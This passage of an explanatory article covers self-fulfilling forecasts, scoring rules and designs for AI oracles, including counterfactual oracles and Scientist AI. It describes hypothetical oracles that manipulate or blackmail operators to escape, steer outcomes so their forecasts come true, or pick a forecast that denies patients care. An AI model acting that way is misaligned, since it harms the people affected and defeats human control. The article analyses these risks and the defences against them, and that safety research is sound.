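The model settles on 60%, the only correct forecast, if training holds the outcome fixed, but it settles on 80%, the report that scores highest, if training also credits it for influencing the outcome.

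Researchers call the method in the middle column "stop-gradient" training because the software treats a chosen quantity as a constant when it computes gradients. For any proper rule with a smooth G, the training gradient is g′(p)(f(p) − p). If G curves everywhere, this is zero only where f(p) = p. The choice of scoring rule therefore affects how fast the model learns, but not which reports it can converge to.

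### Why only correct forecasts are stable

A forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would score better against the outcomes that the first one produced. Under a strictly proper rule, the best forecast for an event with chance q is q, so the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, where the forecast equals the chance it produces. The economist's 80% is not stable, because it produces a 68% chance, and a forecast of 68% would score better against that chance.

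Oesterheld and colleagues describe the same idea as a game. One player chooses a report p and receives the score S(p, q). The other chooses a belief q and does best by matching f(p). If both choose at the same time, they are in equilibrium only at a fixed point, which is 60% in this example. If the reporting player moves first and knows that the other will respond, it reports 80% and the other player chooses a belief of 68%.

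In a follow-up to the blog post behind the 2023 paper, Treutlein and Hudson suggest that the players could be two parts of one AI system, one producing reports and the other updating the system's beliefs. The system would report correct forecasts if the reporting part took the beliefs as given, but it would give the report that maximised its score if that part anticipated how the beliefs would change.

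### Getting to a correct forecast

The simplest way to hold outcomes fixed is repeated retraining. The developer publishes a forecast, records what happens, fits a new model to the record and publishes again. Under a strictly proper rule, each new forecast equals f of the previous one, as in the radio station's trial and error. This process converges to a correct forecast from any starting point if the sensitivity L is below 1. If it starts close enough to a correct forecast p*, it converges to p* when f′(p*) lies between −1 and 1.

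Small gradient steps work in more cases. Treutlein and Hudson prove that steps starting near p* converge to it if f′(p*) is below 1, G curves at p*, and the steps are small enough, however steeply f falls. In the Covid-19 example where the government becomes steadily more likely to act as the forecast passes 50%, the probability of many infections is 5.5 − 10p for forecasts p between 45% and 55%. If a developer starts from a forecast of 51% and retrains repeatedly, the next forecast is 40%, and later ones alternate between 100% and 0%. If the model instead moves 4% of the way towards the resulting probability each time, its forecasts run 51%, 50.6%, 50.3%, and approach the correct 50%.

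In practice a model is trained on whether the infections happened, not how likely they were. If it moves its forecast 4% of the way towards 100% or 0% after every outcome, its forecasts keep varying by about two percentage points around 50%. At a sensitivity of 10, that moves the true probability by more than 20 points. The developer has to shrink the steps over time for the forecast to settle.

For events with three or more outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a similar result under a stricter condition. At the correct forecast, the response must be weaker than the ratio of G's smallest curvature to its largest. This ratio is 1 for the Brier rule, whose curvature is the same in every direction, but can be much smaller for the log rule.

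When several forecasts are correct, the model's starting point decides which one it reaches. In the bank example, small training steps lead away from the middle correct forecast, 60%. If a model starts at 55% and the developer holds outcomes fixed, its forecast falls to 10% and the bank will probably survive. If the developer instead credits influence under the Brier rule, the same model's forecast climbs to 100%, because forecasts now rise from any starting point above about 52%.

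Holding outcomes fixed removes the preference for extreme forecasts, but it doesn't protect the bank. A developer who starts the model at a figure from a crisis year might get a forecast of 90%. Treutlein and Hudson still prefer this method to a system that picks the fixed point to raise its score. They say it could be safer when there are several fixed points, if a fixed point reached by chance is likely to be safe.

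### Learning by trying different reports

The gradient 2(f(p) − p) comes from differentiating the score at the outcome that occurred. In reinforcement learning, the model instead tries various reports, and the developer makes the ones that scored well more likely. This rewards influence if people act on each report before the outcome, as Oesterheld et al. and Treutlein and Hudson point out.

Suppose the inflation model alternates between announcing 59% and 61%. Announcing 59% leads to a true chance of 59.6% and an average score of −0.2408, while announcing 61% leads to 60.4% and −0.2392. Reinforcement learning therefore pushes the model's forecast higher than the correct 60%. Single scores vary so much more than this difference that it would take about 30,000 forecasts of each kind to distinguish it clearly from chance. With more widely spaced reports, the advantage would show up sooner.

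Reinforcement learning can also reward accuracy but not influence. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) analyses a scheme in which the model draws an answer at random from its stated probabilities. If it gave that answer probability p, its reward is 1 − p when the answer is right and −p when it is wrong. On average, the update is half the gradient of the Brier score summed over all answers. For a yes/no event, that is 2(f(p) − p), which has no influence term as long as people see only the stated probabilities and not the drawn answer.

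Choosing between models can also reward influence. Suppose a developer trains one model that forecasts 60% and another that forecasts 80%, publishes each one's forecasts for a while, and keeps the model with the better average score. The scores are −0.24 and −0.232, so the developer keeps the one that forecasts 80%, even if both learned with outcomes held fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues make this point about automated searches over training settings, citing a 2020 paper by David Krueger and co-authors.

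### Regret, and what calibration ensures

A learning method can also aim to have no regret, meaning that the average amount by which a rival would have beaten it shrinks to zero. Oesterheld and colleagues let the rival see the published forecasts and know how people respond, but not see the outcomes, and they score it on the events that followed the published forecast. The rival's best choice is f(p), so the average regret per forecast is the divergence. If the economist keeps publishing 80%, a rival could have said 68%, so her average regret is 0.0144 per forecast. If she publishes 60%, it is zero.

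The result changes if the rival's forecast would have been published in place of hers. A rival who says 80% then scores 0.008 more than an economist who says 60%, so only the score-maximising report has no regret. Under rules such as the Brier rule, minimising regret is also the same as maximising the score if the rival knows the outcomes in advance, because such a rival always gets a perfect score.

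Oesterheld and colleagues measure regret against the outcomes that follow the published forecast. They prove that a forecaster has no regret exactly when its average error shrinks to zero, assuming that scores vary within limits and that the response is continuous wherever the forecaster reports. The forecasts need not settle on one value, so a newspaper with no regret could keep switching between 10% and 90% for the bank.

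Calibration is a closely related standard. A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability used. The average Brier loss over many forecasts splits, like a single expected score, into a calibration part for being wrong and a refinement part for unpredictability. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster can guarantee a calibration part close to zero in the long run, whatever the outcomes. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) builds on this result and shows that a forecaster calibrated in the Brier sense is also calibrated under every bounded proper rule. This excludes the log rule, which is unbounded.

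They also prove that such calibration is equivalent to no regret for everyone who acts on the forecasts, whatever their goals. But this again takes outcomes as given. If a newspaper's 90% forecast of a bank run is calibrated, a depositor who withdraws has nothing to regret, although all the depositors might have been better off if the newspaper had published 10%.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) extends the guarantee to forecasts that change outcomes. An algorithm makes forecasts round by round and adjusts after each outcome. The developer then picks at random one of the forecasting rules the algorithm used along the way and publishes forecasts from that rule. After n rounds, the remaining miscalibration shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The method works even if the developer doesn't know how outcomes respond to forecasts, and even if a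 small change in the forecast can make outcomes jump.

This is consistent with the prophet's dilemma, in which no forecast is correct. Suppose the Covid-19 forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 50%, after which many infections are certain, and 50.1%, after which the authorities prevent them. Someone who rounds to the nearest percentage point reads both forecasts as 50% and sees many infections half the time. The forecasts look calibrated to that person, although each was wrong by about 50 points. Perdomo's worked cases check calibration only with tests that change continuously with the forecast, and such tests cannot sharply distinguish 50% from 50.1%.

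Calibration also does not ensure that forecasts are useful. Perdomo proves that calibrated forecasts of yes/no events are performatively stable, and that in some worlds they have the highest expected loss of any forecast. One example is the case in which 50% is correct but every other report scores better. A score-maximising forecaster would avoid 50% there, but a calibrated one could keep reporting it forever, which would convey only the long-run average.

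### Markets with many small traders

Traders in a prediction market have a stake in the event too, but a trader who can barely move the market's forecast has little reason to misreport. In the model that Oesterheld and colleagues use, each trader i submits a probability, the published forecast p̂ is an average weighted by the traders' shares of the capital, and a proper rule scores each trader separately. If trader i has share wᵢ and reports pᵢ strictly between 0% and 100%, the condition for the best report becomes, under the Brier rule,

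pᵢ − f(p̂) = wᵢ · f′(p̂)(pᵢ − ½).

This is the economist's condition with her influence multiplied by her share. The table applies it to the inflation example when all traders have equal shares.

| Number of traders | Market forecast | Resulting chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 65% | 62% |
| 10 | 60.7% | 60.3% |
| 100 | 60.07% | 60.03% |

One large trader can make the market forecast less accurate. If she holds half the capital and thousands of small traders hold the rest, she reports 63.6% and the market forecast is 62.3%, while the true chance is 60.9%. Each small trader reports almost exactly 60.9%, which is more accurate than the market forecast. But Oesterheld and colleagues note that if everyone read the small traders' reports instead, those reports would influence the event.

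The result describes an equilibrium but does not explain how traders reach one. It assumes that every trader knows f and cares only about the score. If more than one forecast would prove correct once made, small traders could settle on any of them, including 90% in the bank example. Each trader scores best by reporting the probability that the others' forecasts will bring about.

### What current language models learn from

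Developers first train a language model to predict the next word of existing text, scoring it with the log rule. The model's predictions don't change the text, so f is flat and the influence term is zero. Treutlein and Hudson argue that such a model may learn to match its predictions to its beliefs without learning to steer outcomes, because steering can't improve its score on past data. Later models do train on text that earlier models helped to shape, but this resembles repeated retraining, since each new model's own predictions can't change the text it trains on.

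Many developers use reinforcement learning to make models better at forecasting. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model with the negative Brier score as its reward. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a smaller model on about 50,000 questions with free-form answers and 2,000 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. For the free-form questions, the reward was the Brier score plus a point for a correct answer, because the Brier score alone gave the model little reason to try when its confidence was low. This bonus is harmless on settled questions, but if the model's answers could affect events, it would give the model a stronger incentive to make its own answer come true.

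*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compared models trained with log, Brier, spherical and two other proper rewards on 965 questions not used in training. All five had better Brier scores and calibration than the untrained model. The Brier-trained model had the best Brier score, and the log-trained model had the best log score and calibration. The models also generated different amounts of text during training, so the reward may not account for all the differences.

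*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents on resolved questions, proves that maximising a strictly proper score amounts to minimising two gaps, one in the information the agent has and one in how it reports that information. This result holds only when outcomes are fixed.

The training method can change what the model learns even when outcomes are fixed. A popular method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several forecasts for one question and rewards each according to how far its score is above or below the group's average. It usually then divides this difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Suppose an event has a 70% chance and all the sampled forecasts are close to 70%. With the plain Brier score, training pushes the forecasts up with strength 0.6 if the event happens and down with strength 1.4 if it doesn't. Weighted by 70% and 30%, these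 pushes balance. The division makes both pushes equally strong, and because the upward push occurs more often, the model drifts towards 100%, as it would under the linear rule. *AlphaBet* varies the normalisation in one of its experiments.

Scoring each forecast against its group's average also removes most of the reward for influence if the whole group shares one outcome. If publishing one of the forecasts made the event easier to predict, all of them would score better and the average would rise, so the shared gain would cancel, as in Hudson's contest between two forecasters. The reward for influence would return if each sampled forecast went to a different patient and affected a different outcome.

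Some developers train forecasters on live questions because the answers to resolved ones may already be in the model's pretraining text. Xu et al. (2026) warn of this problem in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* and recommend testing models on questions that were still open during training. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train on open questions in *FutureWorld*. Each evening, their system gives a model 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The model searches the web and gives a probability, which the system stores. The next evening, the system looks up the outcomes and updates the model using GRPO, with four forecasts per question and the negative Brier score as the reward. About 36% of the questions had no answer available by then, and the system discarded them.

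After eight days, three small open models had better accuracy, Brier scores and calibration. The model makes its forecast before the event, so the forecast could in principle affect the outcome. But the system does not publish its forecasts, and publishing them would not change temperatures in Dallas. Han and colleagues do not discuss forecasts that change outcomes. Neither their results nor results from resolved questions show whether a model would learn to use its influence. Hudson's small networks did learn to manipulate, but in an artificial world where the training deliberately rewarded it.

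Training on fixed outcomes also leaves open what a model will do once people act on its forecasts. Suppose a model learns to forecast jams on the bridge from mornings when the radio station said nothing, and a jam is 70% likely on such mornings. Once the station broadcasts its forecasts, the model might announce 70%, the chance if nobody were listening, 60%, the only forecast that is correct after drivers respond, or 57.5%, the forecast with the best Brier score. Models that would announce different forecasts here could have had identical scores in training, because no driver had heard a forecast.

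## What follows for AI systems built to answer questions?

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and cannot send money, run programs or control machines. Its operators keep it confined, read its answers and decide what to do. Researchers proposed this design because they feared that a very capable system with goals of its own could do harm that nobody could stop.

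An oracle's answers still affect the world. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that a skilled enough oracle could use its answers to trick, bribe or blackmail its operators into releasing it. The operators therefore need an objective that gives the oracle no reason to try. A proper scoring rule looks like a good candidate because it rewards only accuracy. With such a rule, the designer also doesn't have to specify what people value, which Hudson describes as a famously difficult part of making AI systems safe.

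People question an oracle in order to act on its answers, so those answers can influence the events they predict. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that this influence is the purpose of an oracle and not a defect to repair. McCarthy's assumption that the forecast cannot influence the event therefore usually fails by design for an oracle.

### An oracle with a stake in the outcome

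Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. An oracle scored by the Brier rule maximizes its expected score by forecasting exactly 70%. The patient then gets no extra care and has a 90% chance of dying, and the oracle's expected score is −0.13. A forecast of 71% would bring extra care and cut the risk to 20%, but the expected score would be −0.42. An oracle that predicts the unit's reaction well could therefore choose the 70% forecast without any intent to harm patients.

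Hudson also mentions the extreme version of this worry, that dead people are easier to predict than living ones. A single probability in a newspaper gives an oracle little scope to make outcomes easier to predict. An oracle that writes free text has more, because it can choose wording that makes its answer come true, as *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes.

The period over which the score accumulates also matters. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that an AI maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions might benefit from making the world more predictable. If an answer lowers the oracle's score by 0.1 points today but makes the next thousand questions easier, raising its score on each by 0.01 points, the oracle gains nearly ten points overall. The answer could even concern something the oracle cannot affect, such as the weather. Settling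 the score for each question separately, with no credit for later ones, removes this motive but leaves the one in the intensive care example.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke's main proposal is the counterfactual oracle. After the oracle answers, a random device determines whether the operators will see the answer. Usually they will, and they shut the oracle down with a reward of zero before reading the answer. Occasionally the device hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

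The proof that this makes honesty the best policy is short. Let ε be the chance that the device hides the answer, and q₀ the probability of the event when it does. An oracle that reports p expects

ε · S(p, q₀) + (1 − ε) · 0 = ε · [G(q₀) − d(p, q₀)].

Nobody reads a hidden answer, so q₀ is the same for every p. The report therefore affects the expected score only through the divergence d(p, q₀), which under a strictly proper rule is zero only when p = q₀. The response function is constant when the answer is hidden, as it is for the weather, so the classical theorem applies. An answer that led its readers to release the oracle would gain it no extra reward, because the operators fix the reward for any answer that is read in advance.

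The same argument applies to quantities such as a company's profit F. The oracle answers with a number o and receives a score of G(o) + G′(o)(F − o) when the device hides the answer. The average score depends on F only through its mean, so the best answer is the mean profit given that nobody reads the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also show how to ask an oracle for the most likely value of a quantity and its probability. The payment uses a G that rises with the probability, so the oracle earns most by naming the value with the highest probability. This preference is harmless here because a hidden answer cannot make any value more likely.

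The proof requires the chance of hiding an answer to be the same whatever the oracle answers. Suppose a newspaper hides one bank forecast in ten, but only one in a hundred when the forecast is above 50%, because its editors dislike withholding a warning. If the chance of a run is 30% when nobody reads the forecast, an honest answer has an expected Brier reward of 0.1 × −0.21 = −0.021. An answer of 51% has an expected reward of 0.01 × −0.254, or about −0.0025, because it is rarely hidden and so rarely scored. The oracle would therefore report 51%. Using a lottery to decide whether to hide the answer, and drawing it before anyone sees the answer, prevents this. The automatic scorer also has to resist manipulation, since it receives the hidden answers.

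In the intensive care unit, patients whose forecasts nobody reads get no extra care, so a counterfactual oracle reports a 90% risk of death. The staff read the forecast, give extra care, and the risk falls to 20%. The forecast is 70 percentage points above the resulting risk, but it gave the staff the warning they needed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the general point that people who ask an oracle about future dangers want self-defeating predictions.

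### The price of an unread answer

An oracle that reports the chance of an event if nobody reads its forecast gives the wrong number to someone who wants to know what will happen now that the forecast is out. In the bank example, the oracle reports a 30% chance of a run, but the chance falls to 24.6% when the newspaper prints that forecast. If the unread chance were 70%, printing it would raise the chance to 71.8%. The oracle has no incentive to cause a run or to prevent one.

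Heitzig objects that the counterfactual question rests on a false premise. Anyone who reads the answer knows that it has been read, and knew beforehand that it would be, so the answer "describes the wrong world". This objection is fair for a depositor deciding whether to withdraw money today, but it has less force for a regulator deciding whether the bank needs help, who may well want to know how the bank would do if the answer were not made public.

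Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrate the gap in a small experiment. They trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Profits ranged from 0 to 25 when nobody saw the prediction. When investors did see it, the profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. The network learned only from hidden predictions, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For example, a company that would have earned 6 gets a prediction of 6 and then earns 7.8 once investors see it. A prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but only someone who knew the 70% and 60% could calculate it. By the same formula, a perfectly trained network has a root-mean-square error of about 4.4 on published predictions.

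Some forecasts cannot be scored if nobody reads them. If the oracle forecasts whether a medical treatment will work, and nobody gives the treatment because nobody has read the forecast, there is no outcome to score it against. Armstrong and O'Rourke conclude that the operators must then test the treatment whenever the random device hides the answer. Medical researchers run such trials anyway, but a government could hardly go to war or reform its currency just to score a hidden forecast.

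Operators will be tempted to ask again when an answer is hidden, which undoes the design. Suppose that whenever the newspaper hides a forecast, it asks a second copy of the oracle and prints that answer instead. The hidden forecast is then scored on an outcome that the printed forecast can affect, so the best hidden answer is roughly f of the second copy's answer. Two copies that expect each other to give the same answer can agree only near 10%, 60% or 90%, so the self-fulfilling forecasts return.

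Each hidden answer also does some harm. A hospital that hides one forecast in a hundred leaves ten out of every thousand patients in Hudson's example without extra care, and seven more of them die than would have died with it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant in which answers go missing only inside the oracle's planning model. The oracle works out the best answer for an imagined world where nobody reads it, while the operators read every real answer. No patient goes without care, but the oracle's model of the imagined world must be accurate without regular hidden cases to correct it.

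If an oracle only maximizes its score, any positive chance that its answer will be hidden is enough to make honesty optimal. The rate matters a great deal in training, though, because the oracle learns only from hidden answers. If one answer in a hundred is hidden, a developer needs 100,000 answers to get 1,000 scored ones. It helps to ask many questions at once and hide all the answers together, and Armstrong and O'Rourke show that adding up the scores keeps honesty optimal.

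Their other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list of safe ones. This suits questions that can't be settled if the answer stays hidden. For example, to find the most promising of many research projects, the operators could fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. A short list makes escape unlikely but doesn't prevent self-fulfilling answers. If the oracle may say only "run" or "no run", and depositors treat these answers as forecasts of 100% and 0%, "run" comes true 94.6% of the time and "no run" 91.9%, so an oracle rewarded for being right says "run". Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend this design only where publishing the answer does not change which answer is best.

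### The designs side by side

The table sets counterfactual scoring beside the other remedies that an oracle's builder might use.

| Design | What the oracle reports | Motive to steer that remains | What the builder needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special scoring rule, such as the exponential rule | A nearly correct forecast, for yes/no events only | Strong, towards whichever outcome the rule favours | A limit on the forecast's influence |
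| Conditional questions | The chance of the outcome after each action, reliably only with a suitable payment | Towards predictable actions under an ordinary score, towards the builder's goal under a share of the result | Influence that runs only through the decision, and a measurable goal or a willingness to randomise |
| Payment for error alone (divergence) | Any correct forecast | None from the payment, but a small outside interest can decide between correct forecasts | Several independent outcomes after the same forecast |
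| Blocked gradients (outcomes held fixed in training) | The correct forecast that training happens to reach | None from training, unless the developer also selects models by their scores | Training in which people react to the forecasts |
| Counterfactual scoring | The chance if nobody reads the answer | None from the payment | The ability to hide answers at random and still observe the outcome |

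Only counterfactual scoring exactly restores the original theorem, that honest reporting maximizes the expected score, without any knowledge of how people react. It changes the question to what would happen if nobody saw the answer. A special scoring rule seems the worst choice for a very capable oracle, because it leaves a strong incentive to influence the outcome.

### Scientist AI

The most detailed current proposal for an oracle-like system is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others put forward in 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The paper acknowledges that even a purely predictive AI could in effect choose among self-fulfilling prophecies. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how the design would deal with this. The design divides the system into a Predictor, a trained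 model that estimates the probability that a statement is true, and a Scaffold, ordinary program code that decides what to release.

They require the Predictor's training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no training signal may depend on the effects of the Predictor's own published answers. The developer trains it on a fixed set of data and may not choose between versions based on how their forecasts turned out after release. Otherwise, a developer who holds outcomes fixed during training could still end up keeping the model that best steers outcomes. Events after release may be used as ordinary observations in a later training run.

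LawZero, the nonprofit behind the design, illustrates the danger in *The Case for Scientist AI* with a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the World Cup. He can make sure he is right by predicting that Brazil will lose and then playing badly. Consequence-invariance is meant to ensure that training never rewards the Predictor for influencing events to make its predictions come true.

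The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers. The Scaffold asks it for the chance of a run *if the newspaper were made to print 90%*. This differs from the chance of a run on days when the newspaper does print 90%, since the bank is mostly already in trouble on those days. Each such question has one answer, and the Predictor does not have to find a fixed point. The next table shows a perfect Predictor's answers if the unread chance of a run is 30%. The last column gives the change in the log odds of a run compared with printing nothing.

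| Printed forecast | Chance of a run | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0 |
| 10% | 10% | −1.35 |
| 30% | 24.6% | −0.27 |
| 60% | 60% | +1.25 |
| 90% | 90% | +3.04 |

Bengio and colleagues have the Scaffold choose among the correct forecasts by written criteria that outsiders can audit, such as preferring less predicted harm. For the bank, that means choosing 10%. A guardrail also withholds any answer that raises the log odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. With a limit of 1, it would block answers of both 60% and 90%.

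When no forecast is correct, the Scaffold may release the one closest to being correct. In the Covid-19 example with a threshold of 50%, that forecast is exactly 50%. The authorities then do nothing, and many infections are certain. If they would also have done nothing without a forecast, the guardrail allows the 50% forecast because releasing it is no worse than releasing nothing. A forecast of 51% would have prevented the infections, but it is slightly further from being correct.

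The system as a whole still steers outcomes, now through rules that people can read and dispute instead of inside a trained model, where nobody can see it happening. Few would dispute a rule that favors preventing a bank run. But in an election where either of two forecasts would fulfill itself, whoever writes the rules would be choosing the winner.

Heitzig's paper partly responds to this step. Asking an oracle for a self-consistent answer usually leaves several to choose from, and Heitzig thinks a capable system could learn to exploit any rule for picking one. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of one. The set must be self-consistent in a strong sense. If readers narrow it to any part and act on that part, the resulting probability must still be in the set, and every probability in the set must be able to arise this way. Heitzig proves that a smallest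 such set always exists, so the oracle has no choice to make.

If the answer has to be an interval, and people react to a range no more extremely than they would to the single numbers in it, the interval runs from the unread probability to the fixed point that repeated retraining would reach from there. For a bank with an unread probability of 30%, the oracle would report "10% to 30%", and for one with an unread probability of 70%, "70% to 90%". Both reports are true, though vaguer than a single number, and the second bank is still likely to fail. Heitzig also considers a version that treats all the fixed points evenly. For either bank it would give "10% to 90%", which is too wide to be of much use.

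Heitzig presents the proposal as complementary to Scientist AI, and both depend on the same difficult estimate. To compute the interval or fill in the table above, the model must estimate how people would react to forecasts that nobody has published, but the record contains only published ones. Heitzig lists this as an open question. Even an honest model could get this estimate wrong, and the Scaffold could then publish the wrong forecast.

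### Whether a trained model maximises its score

The main doubt about applying these results to AI is that a trained model may not choose the report with the highest expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues assume an expert that has definite beliefs and does choose that report. Training on a score only produces a network whose past outputs scored well. If those outputs never affected anything, their scores don't show whether the network would use its influence to score better.

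Hudson gives four ways a model could come to exploit its influence without being trained to. It might search, comparing the expected scores of several answers and giving the best one. Something other than training might select it, such as customers who buy from the forecaster with the best record. It might apply what it learned from historical data in a setting where its answers affect the outcome. Or developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradient training. Search seems the most worrying of these, because a model that picks whichever answer would score best still answers every question about the past honestly.

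Bengio and colleagues address this possibility with a probabilistic argument about harms that a Predictor could cause only through many coordinated errors or very large ones. They prove that the chance of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers, the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training losses and the largest factor by which training can raise that share. They argue that the first is tiny because coordinated errors rarely arise by chance, and that the second stays modest because no training signal points towards harm.

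In the bank example, coordination means making contradictory errors about the same event. For the Scaffold to print 90%, a Predictor would have to assign a 90% probability to a run after that forecast, so that the forecast passes as correct, and also a low probability, so that it passes the guardrail. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes, misuse, or harms that need only one modest error. The design is also unfinished, since Bengio and colleagues state what their method for separating facts from claims must achieve but do not supply a finished algorithm. They also concede that a goal-directed process could in principle exist undetected in the network's internal workings, and they rely on the rarity argument to cover that possibility.

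The payment schemes also lose their force if a model does not maximise its score. The proof for the counterfactual oracle shows that publishing an answer cannot raise the oracle's score, but this does not protect against a model that training has left with another aim, such as pleasing its readers. LawZero argues that developers already train AI assistants to please, which amounts to training them to care about the effects of their answers. If the device hides one answer in a hundred, a model that reported 90% for a bank with a 30% chance of failing when nobody reads the answer would lose only 0.0036 points on average.

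Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily intelligent oracle, reasoning that a design that is safe in the hardest case will be safe in easier ones. This holds for less intelligent oracles that want only to maximize their score, but it doesn't show that the design is safe for an oracle that wants something else, even a less intelligent one.
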